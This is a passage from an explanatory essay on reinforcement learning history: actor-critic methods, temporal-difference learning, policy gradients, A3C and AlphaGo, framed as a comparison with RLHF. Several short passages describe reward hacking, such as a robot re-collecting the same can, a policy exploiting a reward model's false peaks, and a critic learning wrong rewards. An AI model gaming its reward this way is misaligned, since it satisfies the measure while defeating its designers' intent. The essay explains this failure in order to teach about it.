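# Actor-critic training, teacher-student training and reinforcement learning from human feedback: their history and their differences

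## Rewards, values and teachers: what a learner can be told

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave from numerical scores of its actions rather than from examples of correct behaviour. It tries different actions and shifts towards those that score well. Since the early 1980s, researchers have often trained neural networks for this in pairs. In actor-critic training, one network, the actor, chooses actions, while another, the critic, learns to predict how much reward is still to come. In teacher-student training, or distillation, one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to turn language models into chat assistants, keeps many of these older methods, but its reward comes from a network that has learned to predict human judgements.

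How much of RLHF is new, and how much is actor-critic training with a different reward, depends on what each network learns and from what data. Comparing the two requires a few definitions.

### A robot with a low battery

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes a robot that collects empty cans in an office and has to keep its battery charged. In a simplified version, the battery is low and two steps of the shift remain. If the robot searches, it finds one can on the first step, but its battery dies on the second and someone has to rescue it. If it goes to the charger, it finds no cans on the first step and three on the second. The reward is +1 for each can and −3 for a rescue.

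The battery level is the situation, s (most texts say "state"). Searching and recharging are the actions, a. The policy, π, is the rule for choosing between them, and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s. Suppose the robot starts by tossing a coin, so both actions have probability 0.5. The reward, r, is the number that scores a single step. The return, G, adds up the rewards from some moment on, usually counting later ones for less:

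G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reward matters, and the closer γ is to 1, the more later rewards count. With γ = 0, searching has the higher return, 1 against 0 for recharging. With γ = 0.9, recharging has the higher return, 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 against 1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −1.7 for searching.

The value function, V(s), is the average return from a situation s if the robot keeps its current policy. For the coin-tossing robot, V(low) is halfway between −1.7 and 2.7, which is 0.5. The advantage of an action is how much better it does than that average, so recharging has an advantage of +2.2 and searching −2.2. Values depend on the policy. With the same office, battery and rewards, V(low) is 2.7 for a robot that always recharges and −1.7 for one that always searches.

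A critic has only estimates of these values, and it compares each one with what happens next. The temporal-difference error, δ, is the reward just received plus the discounted new value estimate, minus the old estimate:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the new situation. A charged robot with one step left has a value of 3, so recharging gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 0.5 = 2.2. That equals the advantage. The match is exact because nothing in this office is random. In general, when the value estimates are right, δ equals the advantage on average.

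The last definition, the KL divergence, compares two policies. The KL divergence of p from q is the sum, over all actions, of p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a)), and it is zero when the two are equal. If the robot has two actions and training raises its probability of recharging from 0.5 to 0.9, the divergence of the new policy from the old is about 0.37. The divergence of the old policy from the new is about 0.51, so the direction matters. RLHF typically uses the KL divergence as a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, a frozen copy of its starting point. Distillation uses it as the error between the student and the teacher.

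### Scores and corrections

Someone who watches the robot search could tell it that it should have recharged, which is instructive feedback, or only give it a score of −1.7, which is evaluative feedback.

Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, distinguishes supervised learning from learning with evaluative feedback by whether the source of the feedback has access to a standard of correctness. In supervised learning, or training on labelled examples, each input has a target response. The error is the difference between output and target, so it has a direction as well as a size. Evaluative feedback comes from a process that may not have access to the right answer. It can indicate success or failure, improvement, or how good a response was, but not what the learner should have done or which way to change.

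According to Sutton and Barto, purely evaluative feedback depends entirely on the action taken, while purely instructive feedback does not depend on it at all. "Recharge" is the right correction whatever the robot did. The −1.7 applies only to searching. Recharging might have earned −5, and the robot can only find out by trying it.

A learner that learns from scores therefore has to explore. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, explain why with the example of a telephone directory. Someone looking for a particular name can stop on seeing it, but someone looking for the better of two options has to examine both, because one is better only by comparison with the other.

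Instruction gives a learner more information than evaluation does, but it is often unavailable. Barto and Dietterich point to tasks that few or no people can perform well but whose results people can still grade, such as master-level chess or running a national power grid. Their argument, made years before anyone applied RLHF to chat assistants, is still about the best short one for the method. A person who could not write a good summary of a long contract may well be able to pick the better of two. This preference comparison is still evaluative, because it does not provide a better summary than the two being compared, or show how much they differ in quality.

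A teacher network gives instructive feedback. For each situation, it supplies a probability for every action, say 0.9 for recharging and 0.1 for searching, and the student learns to match those numbers. They contain more information than the label "recharge" because they also show how strongly the teacher favors recharging. But the student copies whatever the teacher learned to pursue, sensible or not, and copying alone does not train it to do better than the teacher.

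Barto and Dietterich note that a designer can turn any supervised task into a reinforcement learning task by giving larger rewards for smaller errors, but they see no reason to do this, since it makes the problem harder. (On-policy distillation, which scores a student's own behaviour with a teacher's probabilities, does something similar for other reasons.) The reverse conversion does not work in general, because supervised learning aims for accurate predictions across all the likely inputs, while the simplest form of reinforcement learning that Barto and Dietterich describe aims for the one input with the highest reward.

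One can partly get round this by fitting a function to the rewards observed so far and then looking for that function's maximum. Barto and Dietterich observe that the fitted function can be a very poor match to the true reward and still be useful, provided its peak is in the right place. But a function that is accurate almost everywhere can still ruin the result if it has one false peak, because the search for a maximum leads to that peak. This matters a great deal for RLHF, because its reward model, the network that predicts human judgements, is a fitted function of this kind.

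### The fixed critic and the adaptive critic

In his 1995 chapter, Barto split the critic in two to relate actor-critic learning to the behaviour of dopamine neurons.

The fixed critic assigns a number, the primary reward, to sensory input. In an animal, evolution built this critic and experience does not change it. The adaptive critic learns to predict the discounted sum of future primary rewards, which is the value function. It uses the primary reward and its own predictions to compute the signal that trains the actor. In the systems Barto knew best, that signal was the temporal-difference error.

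The second part is needed because actions have delayed consequences. A robot that learned from the fixed critic alone would get +1 for searching and 0 for recharging, and would learn to strand itself. In many other tasks, most steps bring no primary reward at all, which would leave the actor with nothing to learn from on those steps. With an accurate adaptive critic, the robot gets −2.2 for searching and +2.2 for recharging, immediately after the action. The actor can then improve its long-run total reward by learning from immediate feedback.

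The adaptive critic has no goal of its own. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, because values are only predictions of reward. Suppose the office removes the penalty for rescues. The return from searching rises from −1.7 to 1, and the coin-tossing robot's V(low) rises from 0.5 to 1.85. The critic now has different values to learn, but its learning rule does not change.

Errors in the two parts have different consequences. New rewards provide a continuing check on the critic's predictions. If the adaptive critic values a dead battery at +3, the next rescue brings −3 and the estimate falls. Barto reports that the method converges on correct predictions under fairly general conditions, but this does not guarantee that the whole system will learn well. In a later handbook article, *Reinforcement Learning*, he grants that actor-critic learning is not failsafe in theory,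 though it often works. Sutton and Barto add that a critic which learns from its own later estimates introduces a bias that depends on how well the network can represent the true values. They think this bias is often worth accepting because learning is faster and less noisy.

The fixed critic has no such check. If the designer rewards the robot for each can it picks up, and it learns to drop the same can and pick it up again, every prediction can be perfect while the office stays dirty. Sutton and Barto make the same point with a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces, which might find ways to capture them but lose the game. This is usually called reward hacking, and more experience does not fix it, because the learner is doing well by the only measure it has. This is also why Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as outside the learner, even when the learner knows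 exactly how it works. The reward defines the task, so the learner must not be able to change it at will.

In these terms, RLHF replaces the fixed critic with a learned model of human judgement and can leave the adaptive critic unchanged. If this is right, much of what researchers have learned about critics since 1983 still applies, and most of what is new is in the reward. Unlike the rules of a game, a network trained on a limited number of human opinions can score many things wrongly, and the policy will search for its highest scores even where those scores are wrong.

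The claim may not hold in two cases. Before RLHF took its present form, people trained machines by pressing buttons, and it is not obvious which half of Barto's critic such a person replaces. Some newer methods have no critic, or no separate reward model, so a description in terms of swapped parts may not fit them.

### Two meanings of "critic"

The word "critic" causes a lot of confusion. Widrow, Gupta and Maitra (1973), in *Punish/Reward*, used the phrase "learning with a critic" for a system that learned blackjack with no prior knowledge of the game. They rewarded its decisions after a win, by adjusting the system as though those decisions had been the desired ones, and punished them after a loss. The critic only judged the decisions and made no predictions. The system came close to the optimal strategy.

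Sutton and Barto took the word "critic" from that paper but came to use it for the part that predicts. The 1995 chapter uses it for both halves at once. Their textbook is stricter, and does not count a value function as a critic if it serves only as a baseline (a number to subtract from the return), because it then does not learn from its own later estimates. A looser rule works better for telling networks apart. The critic is the network that learns the value function. Whatever gives the reward is a reward model if it is a trained network, and otherwise a reward function, as the 1973 critic was.

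In RLHF, the reward model and the critic are easy to confuse because they can have the same architecture. Each can be a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it reads a text and outputs one number. The reward model estimates how highly people would rate an answer. The critic, or value network, estimates how much reward the current policy will collect from a given point in the answer onward.

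When the policy changes, the reward model's correct output for a given answer stays the same, because the answer and the people judging it are the same. The critic's correct output changes, as V(low) rose from 0.5 to 2.7 when the robot stopped choosing by coin toss and always recharged. The reward model learns from human judgements, while the critic learns from rewards. In RLHF those rewards come from the reward model, so if the reward model is wrong, the critic can become very good at predicting the wrong rewards.

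### Four questions

The systems that researchers built between 1983 and 2026 give different answers to four questions:

1. Where does the goal come from? It may be a rule that a programmer wrote, the rules of a game, a person watching, a model of people's judgements, or another network.
2. What does the second network predict? "How good is this?" is too vague an answer, since a reward model and a critic would both fit it.
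3. What data corrects that network when it is wrong, and does the data keep arriving while the policy changes?
4. What limits the result?

For the can-collecting robot, the first three are easy. The designer's reward function sets the goal, the critic predicts the return, and the rewards for cans and rescues correct that prediction. The fourth depends on how far training has progressed. Early on, the limit is exploration, because a robot that has never tried the charger hasn't learned how much reward it could gain by recharging. Later, the limit is the reward function. If people in the office also wanted the robot to keep out of their way, no amount of training would teach it that, because its rewards of +1 per can and −3 per rescue don't depend on whether it gets in anyone's way.

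## The pole-balancing system of 1983: one network acts, another predicts

In 1983, three researchers at the University of Massachusetts published a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. One small network pushed the cart while another learned to predict when the pole would fall, and most actor-critic training still follows this plan. The program combined learning to predict, as a checkers program had done in the 1950s, with learning to act, as the blackjack learner of Widrow and colleagues had done.

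### Checkers and blackjack

In 1959, Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a program that learned to play checkers better than its programmer in only eight to ten hours of play. To choose a move, the program searched at least three moves ahead, scored the boards it reached, and worked back from those scores, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum of measurements, such as how freely each side could move. Samuel supplied 38 measurements, with 16 in use at any time, and the program found the weights.

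To adjust its weights, Samuel's program needed a measure of how good a position was, but its only measure was the score he was trying to improve. Samuel therefore treated a score computed by looking ahead as more reliable than a score of the current board alone. At each turn, the program subtracted the score it had saved for its previous position from the look-ahead score for the current one. Samuel called the difference delta. If delta was positive, the old score had probably been too low, and the weights on the measurements that had counted in the program's favor needed to be increased.

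Delta is an early form of the temporal-difference error, without a discount or a separate reward. Samuel pointed out in a footnote that delta could always be zero even if the program had learned nothing about checkers, for example if the score only counted the squares on the board, a number that never changes. He prevented this by fixing one term of the score, the advantage in pieces, so that the program could not alter it. He wrote that if the sign of this term were reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces. In Barto's later terms, the piece advantage was the fixed critic and the rest of the score was the adaptive critic.

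Samuel had the program practice by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and took over Alpha's when Alpha won. Alpha played extremely badly in the first seven games, but by the 28th it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player, though it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Delta caused some of the trouble during training, because a blunder by the opponent raised it just as a good position did. Samuel therefore made the program respond more cautiously to positive values. He also found that the program had to rescore the old position after every change of weights, because the weights oscillated when it compared a score from the old weights with one from the new.

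Samuel's program had no actor. It chose moves by trying them out in a search, which required the rules of the game. The blackjack learner had an actor but nothing that made predictions, so after a win it credited every decision in the hand, including any bad ones. This crude method works well enough in blackjack, because a hand takes only a few decisions and good ones turn up more often in winning hands. But in a game with thousands of decisions, the final result is almost no help in judging any one of them.

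### The cart, the pole and the boxes

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, chose a task with this difficulty. A hinge joins the bottom of a pole to a cart on a short, straight track. The program pushes the cart left or right fifty times a second, always with the same force. It cannot leave the cart alone, so the pole never stays still for long.

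The only reward is a failure signal. In the version that Anderson describes in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations* (1987), the reward r is −1 when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from the vertical or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the middle of the track, and 0 at every other step. The program has no equations for how the cart and pole move, so it cannot use Samuel's kind of search. Anderson adds that it cannot undo a push, and that the pole keeps falling while the program computes.

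At each step, the program receives the position and speed of the cart, the angle of the pole, and how fast that angle is changing. It sorts these readings into 162 boxes, using three ranges for position, three for cart speed, six for angle and three for angular speed. It treats all readings in the same box alike, so its task is to choose left or right for each box.

The boxes came from BOXES, a program that Donald Michie and Roger Chambers published in 1968. Politis and Licata (1983) explain in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars* that each box starts with a random action and a clock, which runs from when the cart and pole enter the box until the pole falls or the cart reaches the end of the track. After the first failure, the program reverses the action in every box it entered. After the second failure, each box it entered both times has one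 survival time for left and one for right, and the program keeps the action with the longer time. UNSW's *BOXES Learning to Control a Pole and Cart* describes a fuller version, in which each box stores weighted survival times and counts of use so that a single lucky trial does not determine the action.

Politis and Licata point out a flaw in BOXES. It learns only when it fails, so it learns more slowly as it gets better. When Barto and colleagues simulated it, BOXES averaged about 4,000 steps per trial after about 100 trials, which means it balanced the pole for about 80 seconds before each failure it could learn from.

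### Two elements and one error

Barto and colleagues called their acting network the associative search element (ASE) and their predicting network the adaptive critic element (ACE). These are the actor and the critic. Both are very simple for networks, with just one adjustable number per box. The term "neuronlike" came from Harry Klopf's hypothesis that a single neuron adapts to receive more of some inputs and less of others.

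The actor has one weight, w, for each box. The program adds a little random noise to w and pushes right if the result is zero or more, and left if it is negative. All the weights start at zero, so at first the noise alone determines the direction. As w moves further from zero, the noise matters less and the choice becomes nearly certain.

The critic's number for a box is V, its prediction of the discounted sum of future failure signals. Since the only reward is −1, a correct V lies between −1 and 0. The critic also computes the temporal-difference error:

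δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

After a failure there is no next box, so V(next) counts as 0. The program then resets the cart with the pole upright and starts a new trial with the weights it has learned so far.

Both elements learn from δ, but they need a record of which boxes to change. The actor keeps an eligibility trace, e, for each box. With y = +1 for a push to the right, −1 for a push to the left, and x = 1 for the box the system is in and 0 for all the others, the two rules for the actor are:

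e ← λe + (1 − λ)yx

w ← w + αδe

Here α sets the size of the changes, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the trace fades. A push right leaves a positive trace, so a positive δ raises w and makes a push right more likely next time. A push left leaves a negative trace, so a positive δ lowers w and makes a push left more likely next time. A negative δ does the reverse in each case.

The critic's trace, c, records only that the system was in the box, whichever way it pushed:

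c ← λ′c + (1 − λ′)x

V ← V + βδc

with its own fading rate λ′ and step size β. A positive δ therefore raises the predictions for recently visited boxes, and a negative one lowers them.

Suppose that γ is 0.95 and the pole is in a box with V = −0.4. A push moves it to a box with V = −0.2. No failure has occurred, so r is 0 and

δ = 0 + 0.95 × (−0.2) + 0.4 = +0.21

and the program strengthens the push. If the pole falls instead,

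δ = −1 + 0 + 0.4 = −0.6

and the program weakens it.

If failure always comes the same number of steps after the pole enters a given box, V corresponds to the number of steps left. V is −1 if failure comes on the next step and −0.95 if it comes one step later. A value of −0.4 means that the pole has about 19 steps left and −0.2 means about 32, so the good push gained it about a quarter of a second. If V goes from −0.38 to −0.40 in one step, the pole is falling as predicted and δ is zero. The final crash also gives no error if the critic already had V at −1, because −1 + 1 = 0. By then the program has already penalized the earlier pushes that moved the pole from a safer box to one where it was bound to fail.

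The eligibility traces could not do this alone. With λ = 0.9, a trace halves in about seven steps. A push made one second before the fall has only half a percent of its trace left, so an actor that learned directly from the failure signal would correct almost only the last few pushes, which may have come too late to save the pole. The critic also gives the actor positive and negative feedback during the long stretches between failures, when BOXES learned nothing.

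In a comparison with BOXES, Barto and colleagues' new system balanced the pole for more than 60,000 steps, or 20 minutes, before the 100th trial ended. Michie and Chambers had earlier reported 72,000 steps for BOXES, but only after 600 trials. The two programs therefore reached similar numbers of steps and differed mostly in how many failures they needed to get there.

### Learning from the next prediction

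The critic's method is now called temporal-difference learning. A critic could instead wait until each trial ends and then move every prediction toward the actual outcome. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) uses a board-game example to show why waiting can be worse, and the same argument applies to the pole. Suppose the pole enters a box for the first time and then passes into one where, after hundreds of visits, the critic has learned V = −0.8. This time the pole happens to recover and stays up for another 2,000 steps. A critic that waits for the outcome would mark the new box as very safe. Temporal-difference learning marks it as dangerous, which is almost certainly right, because hundreds of earlier visits are stronger evidence than one recovery.

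The critic learns partly from its own predictions, which may be wrong. If −0.8 were wrong, the error would carry over to the new box until further falls, or the lack of them, corrected it. To guard against the oscillations that Samuel had encountered, Anderson's program also computes both predictions in δ with the same weights, so that a change in the weights is not mistaken for a change in the pole's position.

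Other people also got the system to work, which matters because learning rests on such a chain of estimates. Politis and Licata wrote their own simulation at the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan and also received the University of Massachusetts program, in which they found an error. After they corrected it, the pole hit its limits within a single step, which left nothing to learn. When they lengthened the pole from 0.25 to 10 metres, their version of the system went past 10,000 steps in its 28th trial. It is unclear whether the error affected the figures published in 1983, which are best taken as rough.

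The method continued to work in later experiments. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto reported in *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985) that the controller typically needed about 70 trials to balance a one-metre pole for 10,000 steps. In *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller* (1992), Jervis and Fallside connected the controller to a real pendulum, and its performance improved as it learned. As far as they knew, no reinforcement learning controller had learned in real time on a real pendulum before.

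### Changing the task

Selfridge and colleagues also changed the cart, the pole and the reward after training, which shows how much the critic depends on all three. Each trial ended in failure, and they counted the failures before the system could balance the pole for 10,000 steps.

| New task | Failures when learning from scratch | Failures with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Pole ten times as heavy | 86 | 68 on the standard pole, then 20 |
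| Pole two-thirds as long and as heavy | 119 | 67 on the standard pole, then 6 |
| Track of 2 metres instead of 4.8 | more than 250 | 82 over four tracks, each shorter than the last |

After the change of pole, many of the old predictions were wrong, but each new trial supplied data to correct them. For the heavy pole, the two stages took 88 failures in total, two more than learning from scratch, so earlier training saved failures only if those from the first stage aren't counted. For the short track, earlier training cut the total by more than two-thirds.

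Selfridge and colleagues think training on easier tasks helps partly because failure is an all-or-nothing signal. Most small changes to a bad policy don't visibly affect that signal, so the learner can't tell which changes are improvements. Marvin Minsky and Selfridge had earlier called this problem the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills. An easier task can give the learner a better starting policy, and the critic's predictions guide improvement where the failure signal doesn't.

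Finally, they changed the reward by adding a penalty for keeping the pole within one degree of vertical, one tenth the size of the penalty for failing. This discouraged the natural way to balance a pole, which is to keep it upright, but the system still cut the time the pole spent in that range from 22% to 8%. With a larger penalty, the pole spent even less time upright, but the system failed more often, because the penalty for hitting the end of the track was now smaller relative to the penalty for staying upright.

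Nobody specified how the system should lean the pole. The goal came entirely from the signal the designers had written, so when they set the penalty too high, the critic had no information showing that they still cared more about balancing.

### When the critic cannot fit the values

A table can store any value for each of the 162 boxes, but someone has to choose the boxes well, and a table would be impractical for a task with thousands of measurements. Anderson replaced the boxes with networks that took the four measurements directly as input and had to learn useful features. He compared networks with one and two layers of adjustable weights, over ten runs of 500,000 steps each.

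Random pushing keeps the pole up for about 12 steps. The one-layer system barely learned, and kept it up for only about 16 steps by the end of its runs, after an average of 27,000 failures. The two-layer system averaged 120,000 steps per trial, with about 8,000 failures per run. It improved slowly for the first 5,000 trials and then far outperformed the one-layer system.

A one-layer actor was enough for this task. It can decide which way to push from a weighted sum of the four measurements, because a pole falling to the right needs a push to the right and a pole falling to the left needs the opposite. The problem was the one-layer critic. Falling in either direction is bad and the safe region lies between, so the value function has a ridge in the middle. A one-layer critic can only produce a slope, which can represent one direction as dangerous but not both.

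The system therefore failed even though its actor could have represented a good policy, because the actor never received useful errors to learn from. Anderson notes that even with enough layers, the actor also often gets poor feedback early in training, because the critic is learning at the same time and has still learned very little.

He could not avoid this by training the actor on correct pushes, because nobody had a list of them. Only the critic's training resembles supervised learning, with δ as its error.

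### The policy gradient theorem

The 1983 rules were plausible and worked, but it was not clear what, if anything, they were optimizing. Part of the explanation came from dynamic programming, Richard Bellman's method of computing the best decisions from the values of later situations. This method requires complete knowledge of the task. In Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*, Chris Watkins recalls how he came to see reinforcement learning as the same computation done a little at a time, as the learner meets each situation. The actor-critic design fitted this view well, but it remained unclear whether the actor's combined changes would raise the average return.

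Sutton, McAllester, Singh and Mansour (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, answered this with what they called the policy gradient theorem. Let θ stand for the weights of the actor and J for the average return it achieves from the start of a trial. Let Q(s, a) be the average return after taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on. The gradient ∇J gives the direction in which to change the weights in order to raise J fastest. The theorem gives a formula for it:

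∇J = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a Q(s, a)∇π(a|s)

where d(s) is how often the policy visits situation s, with later visits discounted.

What is surprising is the term that is missing. When the actor changes, it also changes which situations come up later, and one would expect the formula to need the gradient of d(s). A learner without a model of the cart could hardly calculate that. The proof shows why it is unnecessary. The value of a situation is

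V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)Q(s, a)

A small change in θ affects V(s) in two ways, by changing the probabilities of the actions in s and by changing the Q values. Q(s, a) is the average immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next situation. The immediate reward for a given action does not depend on θ, so the change in Q(s, a) is γ times the average change in the value of the next situation. That change splits into the same two parts, and so on for every later step. Adding up all the steps leaves only the effects of changing the action probabilities, one for each situation the policy visits.

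The learner does not need to try every action in every situation either. Since ∇π = π∇ln π, it can take one action at random from its policy and use

Q(s, a)∇ln π(a|s)

which has the right average. For a simple two-action network like the output layer of Anderson's actor, the gradient of ln π with respect to a weight is (q − p)x, where x is the input, p is the probability of pushing right, and q is 1 after a push to the right and 0 after a push to the left. Anderson's rule of 1987 already multiplied δ by exactly this factor. He justified it by saying that unusual actions should have more effect on the weights, and that Sutton had found this useful in experiments.

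### Why subtracting a value is safe

The formula contains Q, while the actor in 1983 learned from a difference between two predictions. Part of that gap is easy to close. One can subtract any baseline b(s) from Q(s, a) without changing the average gradient, provided that b(s) depends only on the situation and not on the action. The subtracted part contributes

Σ_a b(s)∇π(a|s) = b(s)∇Σ_a π(a|s) = b(s)∇1 = 0

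because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1.

Suppose that in some situation the actor pushes right half the time, and that the average return is −0.2 after a push to the right and −0.4 after a push to the left. For an actor with a single weight and an input of 1, the factor (q − p) is +0.5 after a push to the right and −0.5 after a push to the left. Without a baseline, the update is −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1 after a push to the right and −0.4 × (−0.5) = +0.2 after a push to the left. The average is +0.05, so over many trials the actor learns to push right. But each time it pushes right, the update makes that push less likely, because all returns here are negative.

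The natural baseline is the value of the situation, V = −0.3. Subtracting it from Q gives the advantage. The two updates become +0.1 × 0.5 = +0.05 and −0.1 × (−0.5) = +0.05. Their average is the same as before, but both now go in the right direction.

A bad baseline makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their average. With a baseline of +10, the updates would be −5.1 and +5.2, and their average would still be +0.05. A value network used only as a baseline is therefore fairly safe to add. But the baseline must not depend on the action. If it equaled Q(s, a) for each action, subtracting it would remove everything the actor was supposed to learn from.

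### Where the critic introduces bias

The 1983 system uses its predictions twice in δ = r + γV(next) − V(now). V(now) is a baseline, and errors in it do not change the average update. γV(next) is an estimate that stands in for all the rewards still to come. It depends on the action, because different pushes lead to different boxes, so the proof above does not cover it.

In the same example, suppose the critic's prediction for the box to the right is too low, so that γV(next) is −0.6 instead of −0.2. For the box to the left, γV(next) is correct at −0.4. The average update is now −0.05 instead of +0.05, and the actor learns to push left. Changing V(now) cannot correct this. More trials with the same wrong prediction would only make the actor more likely to push left.

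The safe alternative is to wait for the actual return and subtract V(now) from that. If the pole stays up for 60,000 steps, the first update would come only after 20 minutes. The return also depends on every random push along the way, so it is a very noisy measure of any single push. Using the critic's prediction instead reduces this noise but introduces bias. This is usually worthwhile if new rewards correct the critic faster than the actor can go wrong, but not if the actor starts to exploit the critic's errors.

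Two results from 2000 give conditions under which the critic's errors do not harm the actor's learning. Sutton and his co-authors proved that the gradient remains exact if the learned approximation of Q has reached its best fit on the situations and actions that the policy produces, and if its features are the gradients ∇ln π of the actor's policy. The approximation can still be wrong about many things, but its errors cancel out in the directions in which the actor can change.

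Konda and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, reached a similar condition and addressed the problem that the actor keeps changing while the critic learns. Their critic takes larger steps than the actor, so the policy changes little while the critic adjusts to it. The critic uses temporal-difference learning with a weighted sum of features, which must cover the features that the actor's gradient requires. They proved that the gradient of the actor's performance repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero as training continues. This is weaker than finding the best policy, since the gradient is also zero at a mediocre policy that no small change improves.

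Few large networks in use today meet these conditions, because their critics are not weighted sums of fixed features and their actors are updated before the critics reach their best fit. The theorems explain why actor-critic training can work and what a critic has to get right, but they do not guarantee that any given run will succeed.

### Advantage actor-critic

In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih and colleagues (2016) applied the method to large networks that learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels. Their algorithm, asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), ran many copies of a game at once on the cores of a single computer. The copies were at different points in the game, so the network did not learn from one long run of nearly identical screens. The policy and the value function had separate outputs but shared most of their layers, so each could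 use features learned for the other.

A3C also took a middle course between the actual return and the critic's prediction. In the Atari games, it collected up to five real rewards before turning to the critic for the rest:

A = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + γ⁴r₅ + γ⁵V(s₅) − V(s₀)

Training updated the actor's parameters in the direction A∇ln π(a|s) and the critic's parameters to reduce A². A small bonus for randomness made the policy less likely to settle too early on one action.

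The actor still depends on the critic after collecting five rewards, because with γ = 0.99 the critic's prediction at the end keeps 95% of its full weight. The main gain is speed, since each reward now affects the estimates for several preceding situations in a single update, instead of only one. On the Atari games, A3C beat the best earlier results in half the training time, using an ordinary multi-core processor instead of a graphics processor.

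A3C works much like the 1983 system, but with larger networks. A short run of real rewards partly replaces the eligibility traces. The critic and the actor both still learn from the difference between an earlier prediction and a later, better-informed one. The rewards come from changes in the game's score, so the goal is still a rule that a programmer wrote. PPO, which OpenAI later used to train InstructGPT, is also an actor-critic algorithm.

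## AlphaGo Zero: policy and value trained from the rules of the game

Most Atari games change their score often, so A3C had plenty of rewards to learn from, but a game of Go has only one result, at the end. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built two programs that mastered Go, AlphaGo and its successor AlphaGo Zero. Both have a policy and a value function, as an actor-critic system does. AlphaGo Zero also has a teacher, which it builds from the network it is training.

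### AlphaGo: copying people, then playing to win

A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can search every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) used two networks to reduce the search. The policy network gives a probability for each move, so the search can consider fewer of them. The value network estimates who will win from a position, as Samuel's weighted score did in checkers, so the search doesn't have to look as far ahead.

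DeepMind trained these networks in three stages. In the first, the policy network learned to imitate strong players by predicting their moves in about 30 million positions from an online Go server. On new positions it predicted the move correctly 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier system.

In the second stage, the policy network played against earlier versions of itself. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every move before the end. With z as the final result, each move changed the weights in the direction

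z∇ln π(a|s)

This is the policy gradient with the result of the whole game used in place of Q. Like the 1973 blackjack learner, it makes every move in a won game more likely, including the bad ones. It needs over a million games to average out these mistakes. After a day of this training, the network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only to copy people. Without any search, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, a strong program that ran 100,000 simulations for each move.

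The third stage trained the value network to predict the winner when the improved policy plays itself. When first trained on the human games, the network memorized them, because successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each. This gave errors of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

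On a second pass through training, DeepMind used the value network as a baseline for the policy, replacing z with z − v(s), and the policy improved slightly. This was the closest AlphaGo came to actor-critic training, but its value network learned from finished games rather than from its own later predictions, and mainly helped the search.

AlphaGo used the human games only as examples to copy, not to define the reward. During self-play, a program counted the score, and the policy was rewarded for winning whether or not it played like a human. Bad moves in the human data could therefore give AlphaGo a worse starting point but not the wrong goal, whereas systematic mistakes in human judgements can give a model trained with RLHF the wrong goal.

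The policy copied from people guided the search better than the stronger policy from self-play. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people choose a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. So the match version combined the copied policy with a value network trained on self-play. It won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. No program had previously beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap.

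### The network, the search and the loss

AlphaGo Zero uses no human games. Its single network starts with random weights (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). Given a position, the network outputs a probability p(a) for each move a and a value v, which predicts the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

The program does not play straight from p. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Starting from the current position, each simulation repeatedly follows the move with the highest

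Q(s, a) + c p(a)√N(s)/(1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after that move, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, N(s) is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The network's probabilities largely decide where the search goes at first, but the values matter more as simulations accumulate. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it and the program averages the result into Q for every move along the way. If the game is over, the program uses the actual score instead.

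After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the share that went through each move gives the search probabilities, π(a). The program picks its move from these and plays on until the game ends with a result z. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) ln p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The last part, with its small constant k, only keeps the weights from growing too large. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.4, and v is 0.2. The search sends 400 simulations through A and 1,200 through B, so π is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, and the player goes on to lose. The value part is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers v. The policy part is 0.81, and would fall to 0.56 if p matched π. The difference of 0.25 is the KL divergence of π from p. So the policy part is a distillation loss, with the search as the teacher and the network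 as the student.

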